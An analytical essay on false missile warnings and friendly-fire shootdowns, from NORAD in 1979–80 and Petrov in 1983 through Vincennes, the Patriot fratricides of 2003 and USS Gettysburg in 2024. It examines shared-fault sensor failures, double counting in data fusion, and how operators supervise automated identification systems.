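| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| About 02:29 | SAC's screen has cleared; crews stop engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
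| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a routine conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD gives a formal "no" |
| 02:57 | The conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Shortly after the routine conference began, the display changed to show that 220 land-based missiles had already landed. The officers reading it were unharmed, although they were in one of the most likely targets.

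Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for disbelieving the warning. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two reasons would not have helped in November 1979, when the false attack was coherent and the screens matched.

The error arose in the last stage before transmission. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message to show that the lines were working, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the device that composed these messages replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to President Carter, explains that NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and did not show the false missiles. An officer who telephoned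 NORAD could therefore get a reliable answer about the sensors, but NORAD's staff could not see what was on the other posts' screens.

The explanation does not account for the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May, a number with no twos in it, and Brown later told Carter that the suspected circuit could not be made to fail again in tests. It may still help to date a famous story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. He got a call at three in the morning reporting an attack, a second putting it at 2,200 missiles, and a third cancelling the alarm just before he was due to wake the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places them in June 1980. June seems more likely, because the alarm that night ended at 02:57 and 2,200 contains only twos and zeros.

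In another memo to the president, *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) wrote that the right people had recognised the false indication within two or three minutes. It still took 33 minutes to end the alert. Hart and Goldwater accept that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* finds this too generous, given how often NORAD had already said no, and suggests that the officers needed a checklist entry for a warning they didn't trust. That seems right, since they had a procedure for assessing an attack but apparently none for dismissing a warning.

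On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to try to reproduce the fault, and succeeded. SAC's crews started their engines a second time, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. Its duty officer had been following an instruction to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. He was then required, under most conditions, to compare the sensors' direct data with NORAD's version first. NORAD also removed the missile count from the message it used to check its lines and installed a screen showing what it was sending out.

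### September 1983: what Petrov could know

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at a Soviet missile-warning bunker near Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). A siren went off and a red screen displayed "LAUNCH". Petrov recalled that he "just sat there for a few seconds" (Intel Today, *On This Day*, 2025). The satellites had reported one American missile, then more, until there were five (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022). Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

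According to Physics Today, Soviet radars would have picked up incoming missiles only minutes after Stanislav Petrov judged the 1983 alarm false. Popular accounts often list the lack of radar detections among his reasons, but at that point the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were on the way. The lack of detections became evidence once missiles should have been in range, and it then settled the matter. The alarm is usually attributed to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which would affect the satellites' sensors but not a radar.

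Petrov had other reasons for doubt. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles. He also knew the warning system well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time refining its software, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

The small number of missiles was evidence of a false alarm. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that five missiles or fewer would appear in 1% of real attacks and 90% of false alarms. Such a small number would then be 90 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. However, this argument depends on a guess about American plans, and a small first strike against Soviet command posts was conceivable. The same reasoning would also have wrongly pointed to a real attack at NORAD in November 1979, when the screens showed many missiles.

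One correct call is weak evidence of good judgement. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that the American system had produced seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had assessed every one as "no". An officer who always answered "no" without looking at the screen would have had the same perfect record, but he would also have answered "no" to a real attack.

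Petrov's decision was still defensible. He had to report something before the radars could help, and his superiors could still wait for them after he reported. Soviet plans at the time probably called for holding fire until warheads had exploded on Soviet territory, though analysts disagree about whether frightened leaders would have waited. Whether he personally prevented a nuclear war depends on what those leaders would have done.

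Petrov and the American officers of 1979 and 1980 were all humans in the loop, the safeguard people usually take these incidents to support. The Americans were better placed than Petrov because they could compare the warning with data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Designers of a warning system can provide that kind of independent check more easily than they can recruit someone like Petrov.

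### Two alarms from one fault

Suppose two sensors each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 trials, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both do so in the same trial is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now add a fault in a computer that handles the data from both, which makes both report an attack once in 10,000 trials. The rate of false agreement becomes roughly

1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/9,900

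If each minute of watch counts as a trial, the unrelated faults produce a false agreement about once in two years, and the shared fault produces one every week. Better sensors make almost no difference, because nearly all the false agreements come from the computer. Even if engineers cut each sensor's own false alarms to one in 10,000, the combined rate would stay at about one in 10,000.

Satellites and radars work on different physical principles, but NORAD's computers processed the data from both, so testing each sensor separately wouldn't reveal a fault in those computers. The direct feeds to SAC and the Pentagon bypassed them. An enemy could deliberately create a shared fault by forging reports on several feeds at once.

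Requiring two sensors to agree before a force acts delays its response and makes the system miss more real attacks. If each sensor independently detects 99 per cent of attacks, both will detect the same attack only about 98 per cent of the time.

### One report by two routes

The three American screens that agreed in November 1979 were all showing the same report. Fusion software can also count one position report more than once, as it did when the warship in the first section sent the shore station's own estimate back to it. The effect of double counting is easiest to calculate when the two copies are identical.

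A radar reports an aircraft's distance with a typical error of 100 metres. The report reaches a command post directly and again through a relay. If the software takes these for independent reports, it adds their information:

1/C = 1/A + 1/B

A and B are the squared errors of the two reports, and C is the squared error of the result. If A and B are both 100², C is 5,000 and the stated error falls to 71 metres, but the true error is still 100 metres.

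The false precision makes the tracker correct its errors more slowly. Suppose the original report was 300 metres off, and a second radar, also with a typical error of 100 metres, now reports exactly the right distance. If the tracker puts the typical error of its old estimate at 100 metres, it gives the estimate and the new report equal weight and ends up 150 metres off. If it uses 71 metres instead, it gives the new report only a third of the weight and ends up 200 metres off.

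If every report carried a number from its origin, the software could discard the second copy. This stops working once the relay has blended the report into a track of its own, because the software then receives something partly old and partly new, in unknown proportions. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for this situation in 1997, called covariance intersection. It changes the formula to

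1/C = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

where ω (omega) is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the resulting error as small as possible. The two weights now add up to one instead of two. With both reports at 100 metres, the result is 100 metres whatever the weight.

The average of two reports has a typical error of 71 metres if their errors are unrelated, 87 metres if the errors have a correlation of one half, and 100 metres if they are identical. Because the correlation is unknown, the software states the largest figure, which is right for the worst case. This guarantees that the stated error will not be too small, provided that the error figures supplied with the reports were not too small themselves. It does not protect against the misaligned radar of the previous section, whose stated error is too small.

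For a single distance, covariance intersection just keeps the better of the two reports. It is more useful for positions on a map. If one sensor is accurate to 100 metres east–west but only 1,000 metres north–south, and another is the reverse, fusing them with equal weights gives a position with a stated error of 141 metres in each direction, far better overall than either sensor alone. Each sensor's error forms an ellipse on the map, and the fused ellipse encloses the intersection of the two, which gives the method its name.

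Covariance intersection overstates the error when the reports really are independent. The ordinary formula would then correctly give just under 100 metres in the map example, and 71 metres for the two distance reports. With ten independent distance reports of 100 metres each, it would give 32 metres, while covariance intersection would still give 100. Trackers use the stated error to decide how close a new report must be to match, so overstating it lets in reports of neighbouring aircraft. A designer who knows that two radars are independent should use the ordinary formula, and keep covariance intersection for inputs whose history nobody can reconstruct.

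## USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

The officers who dismissed the missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check them against data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Air defence crews in 1988 and 2003 had less time, and they fired. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's computers had tracked the airliner correctly, but its crew misread and misreported the data. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had misidentified the aircraft, and nobody caught the error in time.

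### Seven minutes over the Gulf

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded its own data, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty used to reconstruct the shootdown almost second by second in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The times below are Greenwich Mean Time.

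Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai at about 06:47 from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. It left 27 minutes late, which made the airline timetable in the Vincennes's operations room a poor guide. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had entered Iranian waters during the battle. One of its guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

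Standing orders required American ships to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone had looked at it closely. By 06:51 the crew of Vincennes was reporting it as an F-14 fighter and asking for permission to shoot.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What crew members reported or later remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
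| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | An F-14 or F-4 taking off |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | One remembered 8,000 feet and descending |
| 06:52 | 25 | 8,400 | One remembered a peak of 12,000 feet, then a descent |
| 06:53 | 15 | 11,000 | One remembered 7,700 feet |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | One remembered 7,800 feet and descending |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | Two remembered 7,000 feet |

The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first missile hit 38 seconds later. The airliner had been climbing the whole time, and the crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, had seen it climbing.

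### How a climb became a dive

Some of the low altitudes were probably false memories. One man remembered 7,800 feet at six miles, but the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it. False memory can't explain all of them, though, because the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the officers, had been calling out a falling altitude before the launch. Fogarty's team put the first of these calls 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

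Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that a man convinced he was watching an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have been reading out distances that his listeners took for altitudes, or may have confused the two on his own screen. Successive readings of 11, 10 and 9 would mean an approaching aircraft if they were in miles, but a diving one if they were in thousands of feet. The inquiry could not determine which explanation was right.

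A third explanation that has since become popular involves a reused track number. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. Sides reported the same aircraft over the Link 11 data link as 4131, and the software on Vincennes correctly matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the south-east. Anyone on Vincennes who had memorised the old number and typed it in would get the strike aircraft's figures.

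Someone selected track number 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. The recordings show an aircraft flying at 448 knots, and Vincennes later reported its target at 445 knots when the airliner was doing about 380. The similar speeds are suggestive, but the other aircraft was above 11,000 feet, so it does not account for the reports of 7,800 feet. The U.S. Department of Defense does not connect the five-second selection with the calls of a descent. It rules out two aircraft having shared the number 4131, but not the possibility that someone used the old number. The reused number was a hazard, but nobody has shown that it caused this error.

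### One reply from the wrong place

The F-14 label came from an IFF reply. The airliner replied only in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use, but the ship's identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

He was using a separate IFF unit that received replies from one chosen distance at a time. The unit did not follow a selected aircraft, so he had to change the distance by hand. He left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. At 300 knots an aircraft covers about seven and a half nautical miles in that time, so the unit was still set to the airport's distance after the airliner had left. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, because the humid air that bends radar beams over coastal water can also carry radio signals unusually far.

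The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol on the large screen. The tag did not show the evidence for it. That evidence was a reply the crew had received once, or possibly twice, on a unit whose readings the software did not link to any track. Aegis was also interrogating the airliner automatically and received only Mode III replies.

The captain also took the airliner's failure to answer warnings as a sign that it was hostile. Vincennes had broadcast the warnings on both a military and a civil distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the civil frequency, and he criticised the warnings for not making clear which aircraft they were addressed to. The lack of an answer was therefore weak evidence of an attack, for much the same reason that a missing IFF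 reply is.

The crew of Sides, which had its own radar and IFF, had better evidence available. Two of its sailors thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca and remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it was not heading for his ship. On Vincennes, an officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

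### A screen without altitude

The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to select it, read a number on a small console display, and compare it with an earlier reading. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his air warfare adviser, who repeated the report of a descent without looking at the console display directly in front of him. The airway was 20 miles wide but was drawn on the screen as a single line, so the airliner looked off course even though it was well inside the airway, about three miles from the middle.

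Fogarty found no negligence, and concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his combat system. The officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the captain had less than a minute left. Crowe blamed Iran above all, for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle.

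Crowe himself had been misled. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his first public account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its normal air corridor, but it had been climbing inside the corridor. The false picture had reached the Pentagon from one operations room, even though the ship's tapes held the correct data.

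If Crowe was right about the altitude, a better display might not have saved the airliner, but it would have removed one false reason for firing. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen and a way to make the IFF unit follow the selected track. Crowe also wanted the screen to show "ascending" or "descending". The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing of operators.

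The display also needed to give the source of each item. At 06:54 the entry for the airliner could have read: "12,370 feet, up 11,470 in seven minutes, own radar. Possible F-14: IFF reply at 06:50, not repeated." An officer can read that in a few seconds, and it would have given him a reason to question the reports that the aircraft was diving and that it was an F-14.

### A Tornado that matched the rule

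In Iraq, the software mislabelled the aircraft. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit Tornado ZG710 at about 18,000 feet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, coming straight at them.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot software classified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its rule for anti-radiation missiles was very broad because the programmers had written it to cover the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado matched the rule when it began its descent. The board thought the programmers should have written a much tighter rule, based on the weapons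 Iraq was known to have.

The crew did check the track by interrogating it with IFF, and got no answer. But the rule that produced the label had already used the lack of an answer, so one broken transponder caused the wrong classification and then seemed to confirm it. A report from another radar, or a list of aircraft due back at the base, would have been independent evidence.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had tested Mode 4, the encrypted mode, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the IFF responded to any interrogation during the mission. The airmen had no way of knowing that they needed to follow their procedure for flying home without IFF.

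The Patriot battery could interrogate in Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, it would not have answered in Mode 1 either, so the missing codes may have mattered more for other aircraft than for this one.

The battery also had little information from other units. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly even without an IFF response.

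The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the system had labelled it an anti-radiation missile, which would have threatened the crew themselves, so they had a reason to hurry and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

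American and British officials described the cause differently. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the classification rule and the rules of engagement alongside the transponder. The British account is more useful for preventing another case, because transponders will sometimes fail and a safe system has to allow for friendly aircraft that send no identification signal.

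### What the label should have carried

Some invented figures show how much the breadth of the rule matters. Suppose 2,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery for every real anti-radiation missile. IFF fails on one aircraft in 100, and one in 10 has a flight profile that fits the rule. If the two are unrelated, the number of friendly aircraft that get the missile label is

2,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 2

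Even if the software recognises every real missile, two of every three missile labels are wrong. With a tighter rule that only one friendly profile in 100 fits, the number of false labels falls to 0.2 per real missile, and one label in six is wrong. A tighter rule may miss some real missiles, so its designers have to test for that too.

Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on the denominator. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. According to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*, Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting. Two of those eleven targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. A crew deciding whether to fire needs the second kind of figure, because it has already seen a hostile label and wants to know how often such labels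 are wrong.

The error rate should also be specific to the label. Eleven cases are too few to split by type, and a crew on the third night of a war has no record of that war yet. Exercises and simulations could provide a rough figure beforehand. The screen could then show: "Anti-radiation missile. Fits speed and descent. No IFF reply. No second sensor. In exercises, 4 of 10 such labels were friendly aircraft." (These figures are also invented.) The crew would still have had only a minute, but they would have known how little evidence supported the label.

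### The F/A-18 and the Pentagon's review

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, after the system had shown a false track of a ballistic missile. In the Tornado case the system had mislabelled a real aircraft, but this time the software had produced a track for a missile that did not exist. Narrowing the rule for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented this shootdown.

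Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the pilot bombed the radar.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Fox News quotes the panel as calling Patriot a "substantial success". But SpaceNews reports that the panel thought the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor combat identification and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

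The identification problem was known before the war, which makes it harder to attribute the shootdowns to bad luck. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the panel called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never received enough support for a robust fix.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Giving troops more say in choosing targets helps only if they can tell when the software is wrong. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his account, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

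In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that automation had turned Patriot crews from operators into supervisors, and that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention. Their attention drifts, and they lose, or never acquire, the skill to judge a track themselves. If a crew can't tell when to overrule the software, the system is in practice fully automatic, regardless of its official designation.

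If software mislabels one track in 1,000 and a crew reviews 20 labels per shift, the crew will meet an error about once in 50 shifts. On the other 49, it gets the same result whether it checks carefully or not, and if it misses the error, it may never find out. Ordinary duty therefore gives the crew almost no practice at catching errors. Experiments on automation bias have found that people tend to stop checking.

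Hawley recommends training that goes beyond drilling procedures. He wants crews to practise judging difficult and ambiguous situations until they are expert at it, and to learn where the automation is weak. The British board's findings support him. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained by the Army's standards, but its training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

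DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wrote in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The same simulators could be used for training, giving a crew fifty shifts' worth of errors in an afternoon. Trainers would need to include real attacks in the exercises, because otherwise a crew could pass by never firing.

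Training has limits, however. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It recommends certification before the government awards a contract, to show where a system can be trusted and when it is likely to fail. "Largely fixed" seems too strong, since both inquiries found features that engineers could change on equipment already in use, such as a display, a cockpit warning or a classification rule. But the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed a known fault, which is a reason to certify systems before they enter service.

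### Too fast for a person

The usual defence of automatic firing is that people are too slow. A short-range ballistic missile comes down at about 1.5 kilometres a second. If interceptors can reach it 20 kilometres away, the battery has

20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13 seconds

between the missile coming within reach and its arrival. No crew can calculate an intercept by hand in that time, let alone several at once. A rule that made an officer examine every track at leisure would get people killed, and Patriot's nine engagements are evidence that the automation was worth having.

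The argument is strong for calculating an intercept but weaker for identifying a track. Software can aim the interceptor while a person or another sensor checks the identification. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, not 13 seconds, and waiting would probably have corrected the error. An anti-radiation missile can look like a descending aircraft, so that identification deserves a second check. One workable division would be to let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles and require a person to confirm any type of target that an aircraft might resemble.

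The F/A-18 case is a problem for that division because the false track was of a ballistic missile, the class for which automatic fire is easiest to justify. Checking the same radar's output more carefully would not have helped the crew much, and they needed a second sensor. A missile with a range of 300 kilometres is in flight for four or five minutes, so a satellite or another radar may detect it well before the last 13 seconds. If a sensor that should have detected the missile reports nothing, the battery has a good reason to hold fire. The battery also needs a data link that can deliver the report in time, and the one that shot down the Tornado did not have a link of its own.

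## USS Gettysburg in 2024 and a fused picture with failing inputs

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had few sources to check a label against. The American cruiser USS Gettysburg had many more, but early on 22 December 2024 it still fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea. Several of its sources were failing, and the crew on duty did not know. The US Navy released its investigation in December 2025, after blacking out many of the conclusions.

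### Two shots in about a minute

Gettysburg directed air defence for a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On the evening of 21 December the carrier's aircraft made the group's first strikes on the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis fired back sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites an American official who said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

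Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a timeline from the investigation, apparently in Greenwich Mean Time. The strike aircraft took off at about 17:00. When the Houthis responded, commanders switched some of the jets to defending the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors with his concerns. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

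At 23:25 Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18F Super Hornet on its way to land on the carrier. The two airmen saw the launch and assumed that the target was a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them, and the missile destroyed the jet. About a minute later the ship fired at a second Super Hornet, which the first had refuelled shortly before. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The crew had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. In each case the crew believed the aircraft was an anti-ship missile.

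### Five inputs and their condition

| Input | What it should have contributed | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply that only a friendly aircraft can give | Failing intermittently |
| Link 16 | Each aircraft's own report of its position and identity | Repeated losses in the preceding days and hours |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | Radar data from other ships | Defective, and reportedly down |
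| SPY-1, the ship's radar | Position, course and speed | Coverage reduced until shortly before the shots |
| Radar of an E-2D Hawkeye aircraft overhead | A second view, from above | Faulty |

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on the IFF faults. Crew members described "stale" replies, encrypted Mode 5 replies that did not appear on the display, replies that did not correlate with CEC, and tracks that spiralled. When a reply doesn't correlate, the ship has received it from the aircraft, but the software has not attached it to the aircraft's track. On Vincennes in 1988, by contrast, an operator attached a military reply to the wrong aircraft.

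Every aircraft on the Link 16 network regularly transmits its own position and identity, so friendly aircraft appear on the cruiser's screens without being queried. The network was down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00. It was back more than two hours before the shots, so the outage alone can't explain why the jets had no friendly label at 23:25. The investigation also mentions a separate problem with the position-and-identity messages.

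CEC lets a ship use other ships' radar measurements to track aircraft, including aircraft its own radar cannot see. CAPSS, an Indian air-power think tank, writes that Gettysburg deployed with known problems in CEC, IFF and Link 16. Business Insider reports that the investigation found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment, which affected identification, track sharing and other functions.

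The two radars had simpler problems. A cruiser switches off much of its main radar when a helicopter lands, to avoid harming the helicopter, and one of Gettysburg's helicopters had just landed. The Hawkeye carries a large radar for this kind of surveillance, but that radar was malfunctioning.

Months before the Navy released its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offered an explanation for several of the faults in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an article published by Station HYPO that relied on unnamed sources. By his account, Command and Decision, the Aegis subsystem that handles IFF data, had software defects that the Navy had not disclosed to the ship. Three types of message kept getting stuck in it: Mode 5 replies, the aircraft's own Link 16 reports, and reports from the operators who identify radars by their emissions. If he is right,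 three sources that looked separate to the crew could all fail in one computer, as the satellite and radar data could at NORAD.

Eyer also passes on a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 when the ship fired. If so, there was no Link 16 message to get stuck, and part of the fault lay in the aircraft.

### From friend to unknown to missile

Without IFF or Link 16, a returning Super Hornet is just a radar contact with a position, course and speed. Gettysburg's screens showed the two jets as "unknown", which was correct given the available evidence.

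The crew then had to decide what an unknown contact probably was. They thought their own aircraft had all landed, and the Houthis had been firing cruise missiles. The contact was heading for the carrier to land, but a missile would have headed there too.

The orders made this worse. Eyer writes that when a strike group is under attack, its escorts must destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under that rule, failing to identify a friend has the same result as identifying an enemy. The rule can be sensible when IFF works, because almost every friend will then identify itself.

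As a last safeguard, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before a launch and blocks the shot if it registers a valid reply. This could not protect against a fault in the IFF system itself. The Patriot crew's IFF check on the Tornado had the same weakness.

### What a missing reply is worth

Invented figures can show how much the meaning of a missing IFF reply depends on the equipment. Suppose that on a busy night the ship detects 20 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. Missiles never answer IFF, while 99 per cent of friendly aircraft do when everything works.

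| State of the ship's IFF | Friends with no reply on the screen | Unanswered contacts that are missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1% | 83% |
| Losing half of the replies | 50.5% | 9% |
| Dead | 100% | 5% |

When IFF is working, one friend in 100 fails to answer. With 20 friends for each missile, that makes 0.2 silent friends per missile, so a silent contact has an 83 per cent chance of being a missile (1 ÷ 1.2). If the system loses half of the replies, there are about ten silent friends per missile, and the chance drops to 9 per cent. A silent contact looks the same to the operator in both cases, so if he thinks IFF is working when it is losing half of the replies, he will believe that a contact is probably a missile when it is probably friendly.

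A second missing signal can mislead him further. If one computer has lost both the IFF reply and the Link 16 report, the second absence adds almost no evidence.

### Showing whether a source is working

Several crew members told investigators that IFF failed frequently, yet the people on duty during the shootdown did not know it was failing. Both accounts can be true, because operators who have seen an intermittent fault before may have no sign that it is happening now. Reports of the failures had not gone properly up the chain of command. The operations room had also just changed shifts, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators were unaware of the IFF malfunction.

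A warning at the change of shift would have helped, but probably not for long. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats an unattributed claim that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. At that rate, the warning would be out of date within a couple of hours, so the display has to show the current state of each source.

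The first requirement is to distinguish "the aircraft did not reply" from "the ship could not have received a reply". A crew can test this with aircraft it has already identified by other means, such as its own helicopter or the Hawkeye overhead. If the Hawkeye's transponder is on and no reply appears beside its symbol, the operator should stop drawing conclusions from missing replies elsewhere. Software could run this check continuously and show the result in one line: "Mode 5: 4 of 10 known friends answering. An hour ago: 10 of 10." (These figures are invented.)

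The test must cover the whole path from the aircraft to the screen. If Eyer is right about messages getting stuck, a light that monitored only the receiver would have stayed green all night. Even the full test could miss a fault that affected just a few tracks. The display must also keep test messages distinct from real data, as NORAD learned in 1980. If the warning comes on 11 times a day, people will learn to ignore it.

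The crew also needs to know what to do when the warning comes on. While it is on, a missing IFF reply should not be enough to justify a shot. But holding fire on every unknown contact would be dangerous, since a cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 67 seconds. An officer could radio the carrier to ask whether it has aircraft on approach, which takes a few seconds. The carrier's answer would be independent evidence because it would not pass through the cruiser's IFF or its Command and Decision software.

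### Who knew the jets were friendly

The carrier was expecting these aircraft, and the investigation says that "multiple data points" should have shown the cruiser's crew that the contacts were friendly. It also found that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

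Eyer's examples again come from unnamed people. In one, an operator on Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet that the ship later shot down. The helicopter then landed and the ship reduced its radar coverage. When the radar detected the jet again, the crew took it for an incoming missile. If the software had started a new track, the earlier reply would have stayed with the old one. The SIAP continuity measures are meant to reveal this danger.

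A second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but he reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for others to notice. At least three people may have had the right answer, but it never reached the captain.

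Eyer's further claim that a working CEC would have identified the jet independently of every other system is probably too strong. CEC could have made up for gaps in the cruiser's radar coverage, but a radar measurement of an aircraft's position doesn't show whose aircraft it is, and the ship was already having trouble matching IFF replies with CEC.

The first sign of trouble outside the cruiser came at 23:25, when a military lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols on what the group had taken for an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer who monitors the fighting for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

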